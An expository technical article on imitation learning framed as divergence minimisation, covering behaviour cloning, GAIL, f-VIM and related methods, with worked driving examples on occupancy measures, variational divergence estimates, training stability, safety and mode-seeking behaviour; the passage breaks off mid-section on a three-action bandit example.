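# Stable and safe imitation learning by divergence minimisation

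## Learning from demonstrations by matching the expert's behaviour

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of an expert performing it. It is useful when a task is easy to demonstrate but hard to specify. Most drivers can demonstrate a good lane change, but very few could write a formula that scores one. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, would need that formula. The expert can be a person, but in many experiments it is another trained program, and in some applications it is a slow, reliable algorithm whose choices a small network learns to reproduce quickly.

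Many imitation learning methods compare how often the expert and the learner take each action in each situation, and train the learner to minimise the difference. They quantify this difference as a divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Many practical versions estimate the divergence with a second neural network that trains against the learner, and this setup has a reputation for breaking down. Even when training goes smoothly, the learner may still behave erratically or dangerously once deployed.

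*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) names robotics and autonomous driving as the early applications of imitation learning, and adds text generation and healthcare, where programs learn from recorded treatment decisions. Video games and physics simulators have become the dominant testbeds, and much of the evidence therefore comes from simulated bodies. Less typical systems in the review include one that schedules jobs across factory machines by copying a heuristic, and another that produces synthetic records of people's daily movements without uploading anyone's real ones. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) still teaches the subject through behaviour cloning, an interactive extension of it called DAgger, and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which dates from 2016.

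### A van, a camera and a driver

Steering a vehicle is one of the oldest examples of learning from demonstrations. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its input was a camera image shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and its output was a steering direction on a scale of 30 units, from sharp left to sharp right. A person drove the van at about four miles an hour for about five minutes while the network trained to match the person's current steering direction for each image. The network could then drive at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not seen.

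The *state* is the situation at the time of a decision: the van's position, its heading and the road ahead. The *action* is the steering direction. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Most of the theory assumes that the policy sees the whole state, although a camera image shows only part of it. The *demonstrations* are the recorded pairs of state and action. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state given the present state and action. This setup is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Likewise, a Markov policy looks only at the present state.

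The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, and the *return* of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough planning horizon. With γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, or about four seconds of driving for the van, since ALVINN processed 25 images a second. Pomerleau's network used neither rewards nor a discount factor, but both become relevant when the learner has to account for the later effects of its actions.

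### The occupancy measure

Let a policy drive many times from its usual starting points, and keep a tally of every state-action pair, with later steps counting for less. The result is the policy's *occupancy measure*:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t × Pr(the state at step t is s and the action is a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to one, so ρ is a probability distribution. Equivalently, if the drive ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, ρ is the distribution of the final pair. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) omits this factor, so its totals are larger by a constant factor of 1/(1 − γ), which makes no substantive difference.

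A Markov policy fixes its occupancy measure. Write d(s) for the share of the tally that falls in state s, whatever the action. The van is in s either because a drive began there or because an earlier state and action led there, so

d(s) = (1 − γ) × p₀(s) + γ × Σ P(s | s′, a′) π(a′ | s′) d(s′), summed over all s′ and a′,

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states and P stands for the dynamics. With finitely many states this is a system of linear equations, one for each state, and because γ is below 1 it has exactly one solution. Multiplying d(s) by π(a|s) then gives ρ(s, a).

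Dividing the occupancy of a state-action pair by the total occupancy of the state recovers the policy: π(a|s) = ρ(s, a) / d(s). Suppose the van is half a metre to the right of centre for 10% of the tally, 9% with the wheel turned left and 1% with it straight. The policy then turns left in that state with probability 0.9. Ho and Ermon use this one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures, a result from earlier work on apprenticeship learning, to search over occupancy measures instead of policies, because the mathematics is easier.

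The occupancy measure does not determine what a policy would do in states that the policy never visits, because the division there is zero by zero. Two drivers who behave alike on the road and never leave it have the same occupancy measure, even if one would brake on the verge and the other would accelerate. The correspondence is also limited to Markov policies. A human driver who remembers what happened ten seconds ago can have the same occupancy measure as a policy with no memory, and still drive differently from moment to moment.

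### Copying actions, or copying states as well

*Behaviour cloning*, the method Pomerleau used, is supervised learning of the expert's action in each recorded state. In its usual probabilistic form, it adjusts the policy to minimise the sum of −log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs. This is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence (a standard measure of difference, described below) from the expert's action probabilities to the learner's, averaged over the states the expert visited. Behaviour cloning needs no simulator, and the learner never has to act during training.

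The objective averages over states according to how often the expert was in them, and a good driver is rarely in a bad position. Pomerleau saw at once that a person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there. He created the missing examples in software by shifting and rotating each camera image to produce 14 more, as if the van were as much as 1.25 metres to one side or pointed as much as six degrees off, and he altered the steering direction to match. A quarter of a century later, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) did much the same with off-centre views from two side cameras, labelled with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. Both methods change the data but not the objective. They also need someone to know in advance which errors the learner will make and how to correct them, which is easy for keeping a car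 in its lane but much harder for controlling a robot hand.

*Distribution matching* changes the objective. It asks for a policy whose whole occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The KL divergence shows exactly what that adds. For distributions p and q, KL(p, q) is the average under p of log(p/q), and a standard identity splits it in two:

KL(ρ_expert, ρ_learner) = KL(d_expert, d_learner) + the average, over the expert's states, of KL(π_expert, π_learner).

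Behaviour cloning minimises only the last term. The first term on the right measures how much the states the learner visits differ from those the expert visits, and estimating it usually requires running the learner's policy. If the last term were zero, the first would be too, because a learner that matches the expert in every state the expert visits will visit the same states. With few demonstrations the last term does not reach zero, and small differences in actions can compound into large differences in the states visited.

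In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) tested whether this missing term explains why adversarial methods beat behaviour cloning when data are scarce. The adversarial methods differed from behaviour cloning both in matching states and in using other divergences, which tend to concentrate on the expert's most common behaviour. To separate these two differences, they built a method that minimises the forward KL between the full occupancy measures, which adds the state term to behaviour cloning but keeps the direction of the KL. They compared it with behaviour cloning and an existing adversarial method on simulated control tasks, varying the number of demonstrations, and concluded that matching the states contributed most to the advantage. They had guessed beforehand that rewards in common tasks depend more on the state than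 on the action. If so, the size of the benefit should vary with the task.

In work on recorded highway data, GAIL also produced more realistic lane-keeping and car-following than behaviour cloning, especially in long simulated drives, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026). Because this compares whole methods, it cannot show how much of the gain comes from matching the states. *Learning from Observation* (2025) also cautions that states without actions are generally not enough for imitation. For example, positions alone do not distinguish a car that laps a circuit clockwise from one that laps it anticlockwise.

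KL is one of many possible divergences. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) recovers behaviour cloning, GAIL and DAgger from three different f-divergences.

### One round of GAIL

GAIL was the method that made distribution matching practical with neural networks. It trains two of them. One is the policy; the other, the *discriminator*, takes a state-action pair and outputs D, the probability that the pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon let D stand for the probability that it came from the learner, so the formulas below swap D and 1 − D.)

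Each round begins by running the current policy. In the steering example, the learner drives for a while in a simulator or on a test track, badly in the early rounds, and the computer stores the states the learner passes through and the actions it takes.

Next comes the discriminator. It takes a single gradient step to raise the average of log D over the expert's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the learner's fresh pairs. This is ordinary two-class classification. A discriminator trained to perfection would output

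D = ρ_expert / (ρ_expert + ρ_learner),

so a pair that the learner visits nine times as often as the expert, say half a metre right of centre with the wheel straight, would get D = 0.1.

The learner's reward is then −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. For that pair the reward is about 0.11. It is 0.69 for a pair equally common in the expert's and the learner's driving, and 2.30 for a pair nine times as common in the expert's. The reward depends only on how these two frequencies compare, with no separate definition of good driving.

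The round ends with a step of reinforcement learning on these rewards. Each action gets credit for the discounted rewards that follow it, so a turn of the wheel gets credit if it leads, seconds later, to positions the expert often visits. This delayed credit lets GAIL match states as well as actions. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the policy, because the estimated gradient is noisy. They also included an optional bonus for randomness in the policy, but used it for only one task.

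The next round then starts with a new drive. If the two occupancy measures coincide, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere and no longer provides a training signal. If the discriminator is optimal in every round, the procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that is always finite.

Ho and Ermon tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) on nine simulated control tasks. They trained the experts by reinforcement learning on the true objective, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance at almost every dataset size. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Behaviour cloning did better on a simple reaching task, where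 it needed less data.

The learner needed few demonstrations, but it needed about as much practice in the environment as the experts had needed to learn the task from the true reward. For a van learning to drive, that practice would include a lot of bad driving. The early success also did not carry over easily to camera images. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, found that earlier algorithms often stayed below 20% of the expert's performance on image-based tasks. Their own method, which practises mostly inside a learned model of the environment, matched the expert on most of these tasks.

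### What a close match is worth when the reward is unknown

The expert presumably drives well by some standard that the learner does not know, such as comfort, speed or avoiding collisions. Matching the occupancy measure is attractive because it works for all such standards at once, provided that the reward depends only on the state and the action and its size never exceeds some limit Rmax.

Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, give a proof that takes three lines. Since ρ is the discounted tally, a policy's return is the average reward under ρ divided by 1 − γ. The gap between the two returns is therefore

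(1 / (1 − γ)) × Σ (ρ_expert − ρ_learner) × r(s, a), summed over all pairs.

Replace each reward by the largest value it could have and each difference by its absolute value, and the gap can only grow. The sum of the absolute differences is twice the *total variation distance* TV, which is also the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of pairs. Hence

return gap ≤ 2 × Rmax × TV / (1 − γ).

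If Rmax = 1, γ = 0.99 and the total variation distance is 0.01, the gap is at most 2 × 1 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 2, while the largest possible return is 1/0.01 = 100. Rafailov and colleagues state the bound without the factor 2, which is correct if rewards lie between 0 and Rmax. The gap in the example is then at most 1.

The bound is a worst case, reached only if the reward is +1 on exactly the pairs that the expert visits more often and −1 on exactly those that the learner visits more often. Real standards of driving rarely follow this pattern. The bound can also be weaker than it looks, because Rmax has to cover disasters too. If a collision has a reward of −1,000 and an ordinary second of driving has a reward of at most 1, then Rmax is 1,000, and the same total variation distance allows a gap of 2,000.

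GAIL does not minimise total variation directly. Xu, Li and Yu (2020) show in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* that, for the Jensen–Shannon and several other divergences, the return gap is at most proportional to the square root of the divergence, so cutting the divergence a hundredfold tightens the bound only tenfold. Their corresponding bound for behaviour cloning has 1/(1 − γ)² in place of 1/(1 − γ), which reflects compounding error. They add that this does not make GAIL the better method overall. Its advantage depends on the optimisation succeeding, and adversarial optimisation may fail.

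### Three kinds of stability, and safety

"Stable" has at least three meanings in this field, and a method can have one kind of stability without the others.

*Training stability* means that the learner and discriminator settle near a good solution. Suppose the learner drives the van too far to the right. The discriminator learns to associate the right-hand side with the learner, so the rewards push the van left. Once the van has moved, the discriminator is out of date and has to change too. The van may settle in the middle of the road or keep swinging from side to side. The underlying difficulty is that the reward changes as the learner learns, which Rafailov and colleagues list among the obstacles to practical use.

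*Numerical stability* means that rewards and gradients stay finite and of a usable size. GAIL's reward is about 4.6 at D = 0.99 and 9.2 at D = 0.9999, and it becomes infinite if the computer rounds D to exactly 1. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a remedy that caps the reward at a fixed maximum. *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation* (Arumugam, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reports numerical instabilities with other f-divergences too. Numerical stability does not by itself prevent unsafe behaviour, such as a chase across a road.

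A trained policy has *closed-loop stability* if small errors die out rather than grow when it drives by itself, with each action affecting the next image it receives. Pomerleau trained one network on a dirt road with a ditch on the right. Training gave no sign of a problem, and the network drove without trouble in that direction. When the van came back the other way, it swerved from side to side, because the road's edges were faint and the network had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left.

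*Safety* means avoiding particular harmful outcomes that someone has named, such as striking a pedestrian or leaving the road at speed, and none of the three kinds of stability ensures it. Settled training shows that the learner has come close to the expert, but the expert may speed. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists copying the expert's inaccuracies among the limitations of imitation learning for driving. Finite rewards are even weaker evidence of safety, since a policy can learn a dangerous habit from them. Closed-loop stability is not enough either, because a car that always returns smoothly to the centre of its lane will do so even when someone is standing there. Avoiding the pedestrian must therefore be a requirement of its own, included in the demonstrations, the objective or a separate check on the policy's actions. For this reason, recent work such as *Distributionally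 Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) names safety as a goal alongside robustness.

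## How a divergence is estimated from samples

A divergence compares two occupancy measures, but only samples from each are available during training. These are two lists of state-action pairs, one from the expert's recordings and one from the learner's latest run. With continuous positions and speeds, hardly any pair appears in both lists, so counting cannot give the density ratio. The usual solution is to maximise a lower bound on the divergence that needs only one average over each list.

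### The f-divergence

Write u(s, a) for the density ratio, ρ_expert(s, a) / ρ_learner(s, a). An *f-divergence* is the average, over the learner's pairs, of some function f of this ratio:

D_f(ρ_expert, ρ_learner) = Σ ρ_learner(s, a) × f(u(s, a)), summed over all pairs.

The function f must be convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and f(1) must be 0. If the two occupancy measures are equal, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the forward KL, because ρ_learner × u is just ρ_expert. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives the reverse KL. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

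To simplify the arithmetic, we can ignore the steering and record only whether the van is right or left of the middle of the lane. The expert spends half the time on each side, so its distribution is (0.5, 0.5). The learner drifts to the right, and its distribution is (0.8, 0.2). The expert-to-learner density ratios are 0.625 and 2.5, and the forward KL is 0.5 × log 0.625 + 0.5 × log 2.5 = 0.223.

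### The variational bound

The bound rests on one fact about convex curves, which is that they lie on or above their tangents. Take the straight line ut, which passes through the origin with slope t, and lower it until it just touches the graph of f from below. The distance it has to drop is the *convex conjugate* of f:

f*(t) = the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u.

For the forward KL, ut − u log u is largest where its derivative, t − log u − 1, is zero. That happens at u = exp(t − 1), and substituting this back gives f*(t) = exp(t − 1).

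The bound follows in four lines.

1. By the definition of the conjugate, f(u) ≥ ut − f*(t) for every u and every t.
2. The slope may differ from one state-action pair to the next. Call it T(s, a), so that f(u) ≥ uT − f*(T) at each pair.
3. Multiply by ρ_learner and sum over all pairs: D_f ≥ Σ ρ_learner × u × T − Σ ρ_learner × f*(T).
4. Since ρ_learner × u = ρ_expert, D_f ≥ (average of T over the expert's pairs) − (average of f*(T) over the learner's pairs).

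The bound no longer contains the density ratio, so samples are enough to approximate both averages. T is the *variational function*. Any T gives a valid lower bound, and the best T makes line 1 an equality at every pair. A tangent line has the same slope as the curve where they touch, so the best choice is T = f′(u), the derivative of f at the density ratio.

In the example, f′(u) = 1 + log u, which is 0.530 on the right of the lane and 1.916 on the left, and averages 1.223 over the expert's driving. The conjugate takes the values 0.625 and 2.5, and averages exactly 1 over the learner's driving. Subtracting the second average from the first gives 0.223, the true forward KL. A cruder function with the values 0.8 and 1.6 gives 1.2 − 1.019 = 0.181. It is still higher where the expert is more common than the learner, but it underestimates the divergence by about a fifth.

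Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, proved the bound and studied what happens when averages over n samples replace the exact ones. Their estimate of the KL converges to the true value if the KL is finite and the set of candidate functions contains the true ratio without being too large. If the functions are smooth enough, the error shrinks like 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The density ratio is harder to learn, with an error that shrinks like n^(−α/(d + 2α)), where d is the number of dimensions and α measures smoothness. With d = 20 and α = 11, halving the error takes about 14 times as much data.

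These guarantees assume independent samples, two fixed distributions, and an optimisation problem that can be solved exactly. Adversarial imitation breaks all three assumptions, because successive moments of one drive depend on each other, the learner's distribution changes every round, and training a neural network may produce a T that is far from the best.

### From f-GAN to f-VIM

*f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) turned the estimator into a method for training generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and a second classifies images as real or generated. The paper showed that the original training objective is one case of the variational bound, and that the bound for any f-divergence can be used instead. The second network maximises the bound, and the generator minimises it.

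The function f*(t) is finite only for some values of t (for the reverse KL, t must be negative), but a network's raw output V can be any number. Nowozin and colleagues therefore set T = g(V), where the *output activation* g is a final function that maps V into the permitted range.

They tested the estimate by fitting a single bell curve to a mixture of several, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The best possible fit had a forward KL of 0.2831, and the trained bound ended at 0.2801. The gap was wider for Jeffrey's divergence, the sum of the forward and reverse KL, where the exact value was 0.5705 and the bound ended at 0.5151. The estimates for all five divergences were slightly low. The test was easy because the data were one-dimensional and every training step used over a thousand fresh samples from each distribution.

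Ke and colleagues adapted the method to imitation. An image generator is itself a neural network, so a computer can differentiate the bound straight through it. A policy's data also depends on an environment with unknown dynamics, so the policy has to improve by reinforcement learning instead. Their algorithm, f-VIM (the last three letters stand for "variational imitation"), uses episodes of a fixed length with no discounting:

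1. Record the expert's episodes, and start with an untrained policy and an untrained network V.
2. Run the current policy and store its state-action pairs.
3. Take a gradient step on V to raise the sum of g(V) over the expert's pairs minus the sum of f*(g(V)) over the learner's pairs.
4. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward f*(g(V)), and credit each action with all the rewards from that step to the end of the episode.
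5. Take a policy-gradient step, which makes actions with more credit more likely, and go back to step 2.

To change the divergence, one changes f* and g. The last column of the table gives the divergence between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2).

| Divergence | f(u) | Conjugate f*(t) | Best T | Output activation g(V) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | exp(t − 1), for any t | 1 + log u | V | 0.223 |
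| Reverse KL | −log u | −1 − log(−t), for t < 0 | −1/u | −exp(−V) | 0.193 |
| Jensen–Shannon, doubled | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | −log(2 − exp(t)), for t < log 2 | log(2u/(u + 1)) | log 2 − log(1 + exp(−V)) | 0.101 |
| Total variation | half the distance from u to 1 | t, for t from −½ to ½ | −½ if u < 1, ½ if u > 1 | ½ tanh(V) | 0.300 |

Anyone implementing f-VIM should check the reverse-KL row of the original table, because the best function it lists, 1 + log u − 1/u, is the one for Jeffrey's divergence. The row also gives −exp(V) as the activation, which keeps T negative but means that a high V indicates the learner instead of the expert. The reverse-KL objective elsewhere in the same paper uses −exp(−V), as does a table in *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), which applies f-divergences to language models.

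For the Jensen–Shannon row, setting D = 1/(1 + exp(−V)) turns the bound into GAIL's discriminator objective and the reward in step 4 into GAIL's reward, both up to a constant.

In general, f*(T) is a sensible reward because, with the best T, it equals u f′(u) − f(u), the rate at which the divergence falls as the learner visits that pair more often. For the forward KL this is the density ratio, which is 0.625 on the right of the lane and 2.5 on the left, so the policy gets more reward by moving left.

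For the forward KL, this reward gives the policy a signal because it stays fixed while the policy takes its step. In the example, the learner's average reward is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. If the learner moves to (0.7, 0.3), its average reward under the old ratios rises to 1.19. Ghasemipour and colleagues argue instead that the forward KL is an exception and that the reward gives no signal, because its average over the learner's own pairs is always 1. The average does return to 1 when the ratios are updated, so it can't be used to measure progress.

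The plain versions of f-VIM learned slowly and got stuck on simulated robots. Ke and colleagues got reliable results only by mixing in the true task reward with a weight of 0.2. With that addition, the reverse-KL version outperformed GAIL on three of six tasks and roughly matched it on the others. This is weak evidence about imitation, because imitation learning is meant to work without the true reward.

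*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes how current methods mostly skip the variational function and train an ordinary classifier. The classifier's output D gives the density ratio directly, u = D/(1 − D), so one classifier can serve any f-divergence. However, the result is no longer a lower bound on the divergence. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.333 and 0.75 in the example, where the correct values are 0.385 and 0.714. The estimated ratios are then 0.5 and 3. Averaging log u over the expert's driving gives a forward KL of 0.20, which is too low, while averaging u log u over the learner's driving gives 0.38, which is much too high.

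### Which method minimises which divergence

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the min–max problem over the policy and T as the general form that yields GAIL and other methods for different choices of f. Imitation methods do not all fit this form equally well. Some compare state-action pairs, and others compare *trajectories*, which are complete sequences of states and actions.

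Ke and colleagues proved that the f-divergence between state-action distributions is never larger than the f-divergence between trajectory distributions. Spreading each trajectory's probability evenly over its steps leaves every density ratio unchanged, so the divergence stays the same. Pooling all the steps that contain the same state-action pair then cannot increase the divergence, because f is convex. If two steps have learner probabilities q₁ and q₂ and ratios u₁ and u₂, pooling replaces q₁f(u₁) + q₂f(u₂) with (q₁ + q₂)f(ū), where ū is the average of u₁ and u₂ weighted by q₁ and q₂.

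The state-action divergence can be much smaller than the divergence between trajectories. Suppose a road has two identical obstacles, and the van is back in the middle of the lane before each. The expert passes both on the left or both on the right, with equal probability, while the learner picks a side at random at each obstacle. Both pass half of the obstacles on the left, so the state-action divergence is zero. But half of the learner's drives switch sides, which the expert never does, so the forward KL between trajectories is log 2, or 0.69. Methods compare state-action pairs anyway, because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length and no realistic dataset could cover them.

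| Method | Divergence | What it compares | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Forward KL | Trajectories | Exact |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | State-action pairs | Exact with a perfect discriminator and no bonus for randomness |
| AIRL | Reverse KL | State-action pairs | Exact with a perfect discriminator and episodes of fixed length |
| FAIRL | Forward KL | State-action pairs | The average reward is minus the divergence, with a perfect discriminator |
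| DAgger | Total variation | Trajectories | Minimises an upper bound |

Behaviour cloning corresponds exactly to minimising the forward KL between trajectories, because the starting state and the dynamics cancel out of a trajectory's density ratio, leaving only the action probabilities. For episodes of H steps, this KL is H times the KL between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states. Behaviour cloning minimises that average, which is also the action term of the state-action KL. By the theorem, the state term is therefore at most H − 1 times the action term. With 100 steps and an action term of 0.01, the state term could be as large as 0.99.

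AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, 2018) rewards the learner with log D − log(1 − D), which equals log u if the discriminator is perfect. The reverse-KL reward from the table is log u − 1. The −1 makes no difference if all episodes have the same length, or end with a fixed probability at every step. If the policy can affect when an episode ends, subtracting 1 per step favours shorter episodes.

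FAIRL is the forward-KL method that Ghasemipour and colleagues built for their comparison with behaviour cloning. Its average reward equals minus the forward KL, but the gradient that a policy step follows may differ from the gradient of minus the forward KL, because the step holds the reward fixed.

DAgger, which asks the expert to label states that the learner has visited, has the loosest connection to a divergence between trajectories. It minimises the average action KL over the learner's states, and the total variation between trajectories is at most H times the square root of that average, where H is the number of steps. With 1,000 steps and an action KL of only 0.0001, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. Ghasemipour and colleagues classify DAgger by what it minimises directly, the forward KL between action probabilities over all the states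 collected so far.

### What the estimate cannot tell

GAIL's discriminator takes one gradient step per round, so it is never perfect, and the estimate is below the true divergence by an unknown amount. A low estimate is therefore no evidence that two distributions are close, although a high one is good evidence that they differ. For example, the constant function T = 1 gives a forward-KL bound of 0 for any two policies, however different they are. A fall in the estimate from 0.223 to 0.181 might mean that the learner has improved, or only that T has become worse.

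Minimisation makes the problem worse, because searching for low estimates also finds policies whose divergence the estimator happens to underestimate. Ke and colleagues tested for this effect on two toy problems, one with three actions and one on a three-by-three grid, where they could compute the exact divergences. Among the policies with the lowest 1% of estimates, the estimated forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences were often much lower than the true ones. Estimates of the reverse KL were less affected.

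With finite data, the estimate can also be too high, because the bound holds for the true averages and not for averages over the samples used to train T. If the two lists have no pair in common, a flexible network could output 10 on all of the expert's pairs and −10 on all of the learner's. The estimated forward KL would then be about 10, even if the policies were identical. Testing T on demonstrations not used in training would reveal the error, but there are often too few demonstrations to set many aside.

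The reverse KL is difficult to estimate because its best function, −1/u, has no lower limit and is most extreme where the expert's data are thinnest. Suppose the learner spends 1% of its time on the verge and the expert spends 0.001%. The best T there is −1,000, and the verge contributes about 0.07 to the reverse KL. If the expert never drives on the verge, the reverse KL is infinite. A thousand recorded pairs would contain no visit to the verge 99% of the time in the first case and always in the second, so the recordings give little evidence of which case is true.

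A better estimator cannot remove this limitation. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) studies methods that give a high-confidence lower bound on a KL divergence without assumptions about the distributions. Its theorem implies that, for the reverse KL, such a method almost never gives a bound above log N from N independent expert samples, even if it is given the learner's exact distribution. With 1,000 samples the limit is 6.9, and certifying a divergence of 10 would take about 22,000 samples.

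The proof uses an imaginary second expert that behaves like the real one, except that each sample has a 1/N chance of coming from the learner's distribution instead. The imaginary expert does anything the learner does at least 1/N as often, so the reverse KL between them is at most log N. At least a quarter of the time, none of the N samples from the imaginary expert comes from the learner's distribution, so they look just like samples from the real expert. A method that must be correct for both experts therefore cannot give a value above log N for either.

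For the forward KL, the ceiling depends on the number of learner samples, which a simulator can easily supply. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the result for n samples from each distribution, with a ceiling of log n. Ke and colleagues point out that a finite sample cannot show everything the expert might do, so without further assumptions the only safe upper limit on the reverse KL is infinity.

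These results restrict what anyone can guarantee about the size of a divergence. Training needs only a direction of improvement, though, and a poor estimate of the size may still provide one. McAllester and Stratos allow that estimators without guarantees can be useful. But the final training loss is not reliable evidence that a policy is good, so someone has to test the policy separately.

### Noise, expert queries and other distances

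As one remedy, Ke and colleagues propose adding random noise to both the expert's and the learner's data. Suppose the expert always drives exactly in the middle of the lane and the learner exactly half a metre to the right. The distributions do not overlap, so the reverse KL is infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2, and it would still be log 2 if the learner were one centimetre off, so it doesn't show whether the learner is getting closer. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ turns each position into a bell curve, and the KL between two such curves a distance d apart is d²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.25 metres, the learner's KL is 2, and it falls smoothly as the learner approaches the middle. But too much noise hides real errors. With σ = 1 metre, the same half-metre error gives a KL of only 0.125.

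The reverse KL is much easier to estimate if an expert is available throughout training to supply an action for each state the learner visits. The reverse KL between trajectory distributions equals H times the average, over the learner's states, of the KL from the learner's action probabilities to the expert's. With the expert's actions in those states, the discriminator only has to compare actions within the same state, so the ratio of state frequencies doesn't have to be estimated. Ke and colleagues derived this version and expected it to need a much simpler function.

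They also suggest replacing f-divergences with *integral probability metrics*. Such a metric is the largest difference, over a chosen family of functions, between a function's average over the expert's pairs and its average over the learner's. It requires no conjugate or density ratio. Total variation already has this form, since its conjugate is t, but it is as uninformative as Jensen–Shannon when the distributions do not overlap. The choice of family is therefore crucial. *Wasserstein distance* allows only functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance, and it equals the smallest average distance the learner's samples would have to move to match the expert's. For the van half a metre off centre it is 0.5, and it shrinks in proportion as the van gets closer to the centre.

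Ke and colleagues suggested both the noise and the metrics but did not test them. Chirra and colleagues later trained their policies with a classifier, but judged the finished policies by the Wasserstein distance between their behaviour and the demonstrations. This distance does not depend on the classifier's errors, but it does depend on how one measures distance between states. For a van, someone has to decide how many degrees of heading error count as much as a metre of sideways error.

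## What each divergence makes the learner copy

The choice of divergence matters mainly when the learner cannot match the expert exactly, because divergences rank imperfect copies differently. If an exact match is possible, every divergence is zero at the same policy. Ke and colleagues illustrate this with a racing driver who steers round an obstacle, sometimes to the left and sometimes right. Each route is a *mode*, a distinct cluster of behaviour in the demonstrations. Their learner draws its steering from a single bell curve of fixed width, so it cannot represent both routes, and behaviour cloning makes it steer between them into the obstacle.

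Suppose the obstacle is a tree. The expert passes 2 metres to the left or right of its centre, equally often, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres around each route. A car that comes within 1 metre of the centre hits the tree. The table compares three bell curves for the learner's position.

| Learner's bell curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Drives that hit the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on the tree, standard deviation 0.3 m | 21.5 | 17.5 | Nearly all |
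| Centred on the tree, standard deviation 2.02 m | 1.2 | 7.4 | 38% |
| Centred on the left-hand route, standard deviation 0.3 m | 43.8 | 0.7 | Almost none |

If the width is fixed at 0.3 metres, the forward KL is lowest when the curve is centred on the tree. If the learner can also adjust the width, the wide curve in the second row has the lowest forward KL of all bell curves, but a learner that follows it still hits the tree in more than a third of drives. The reverse KL is lowest when the learner takes one route every time.

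### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

The forward KL is the average of log(ρ_expert/ρ_learner) over the expert's state-action pairs. If the expert sometimes goes right and the learner almost never does, the ratio there is huge, and it becomes infinite if the learner never goes right. Pairs that only the learner visits don't enter the average, so the forward KL penalises hitting the tree only indirectly, because doing so leaves less probability for the two routes. Minimising the forward KL spreads the learner over everything the expert does, which researchers call *mode-covering*.

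The reverse KL is the average of log(ρ_learner/ρ_expert) over the learner's pairs. It heavily penalises a learner that goes to the tree, because the expert does not go there. Leaving out the right-hand route adds no penalty, because the average includes only pairs the learner visits. Minimising the reverse KL therefore concentrates the learner on behaviour that the expert often shows, which is called *mode-seeking*.

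Leaving out a route does have a small indirect cost. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, works it out for modes that do not overlap. If the learner keeps to one mode, and the expert uses that mode with probability w, the reverse KL is

(the reverse KL from the learner to that mode alone) − log w.

When two routes are equally common and the learner fits one of them perfectly, this is log 2, or 0.69, as in the table. If the expert goes left 90% of the time, the value is 0.11 for always going left and 2.30 for always going right. Minimising it therefore favours the common route, unless the learner can copy the rare one much more accurately.

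In practice the learner may not find the better route. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) fits one bell curve to a target with two well-separated peaks, and the reverse KL has a local minimum at each peak. A learner that starts near the right-hand route will probably stay there, because every small move away increases the reverse KL.

### A choice between three actions

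Ke and colleagues reduce the problem to a *bandit*, a task with a single state, so only the choice of action matters. The expert picks action a or b with equal probability and never picks c, which corresponds to hitting the tree. The learner can always pick a (policy A), always pick b (policy B), or use policy M, which picks a, b and c with probabilities ε, ε and 1 − 2ε. Policy M is the only one that uses both of the expert's actions, but it also picks c unless ε is one half.

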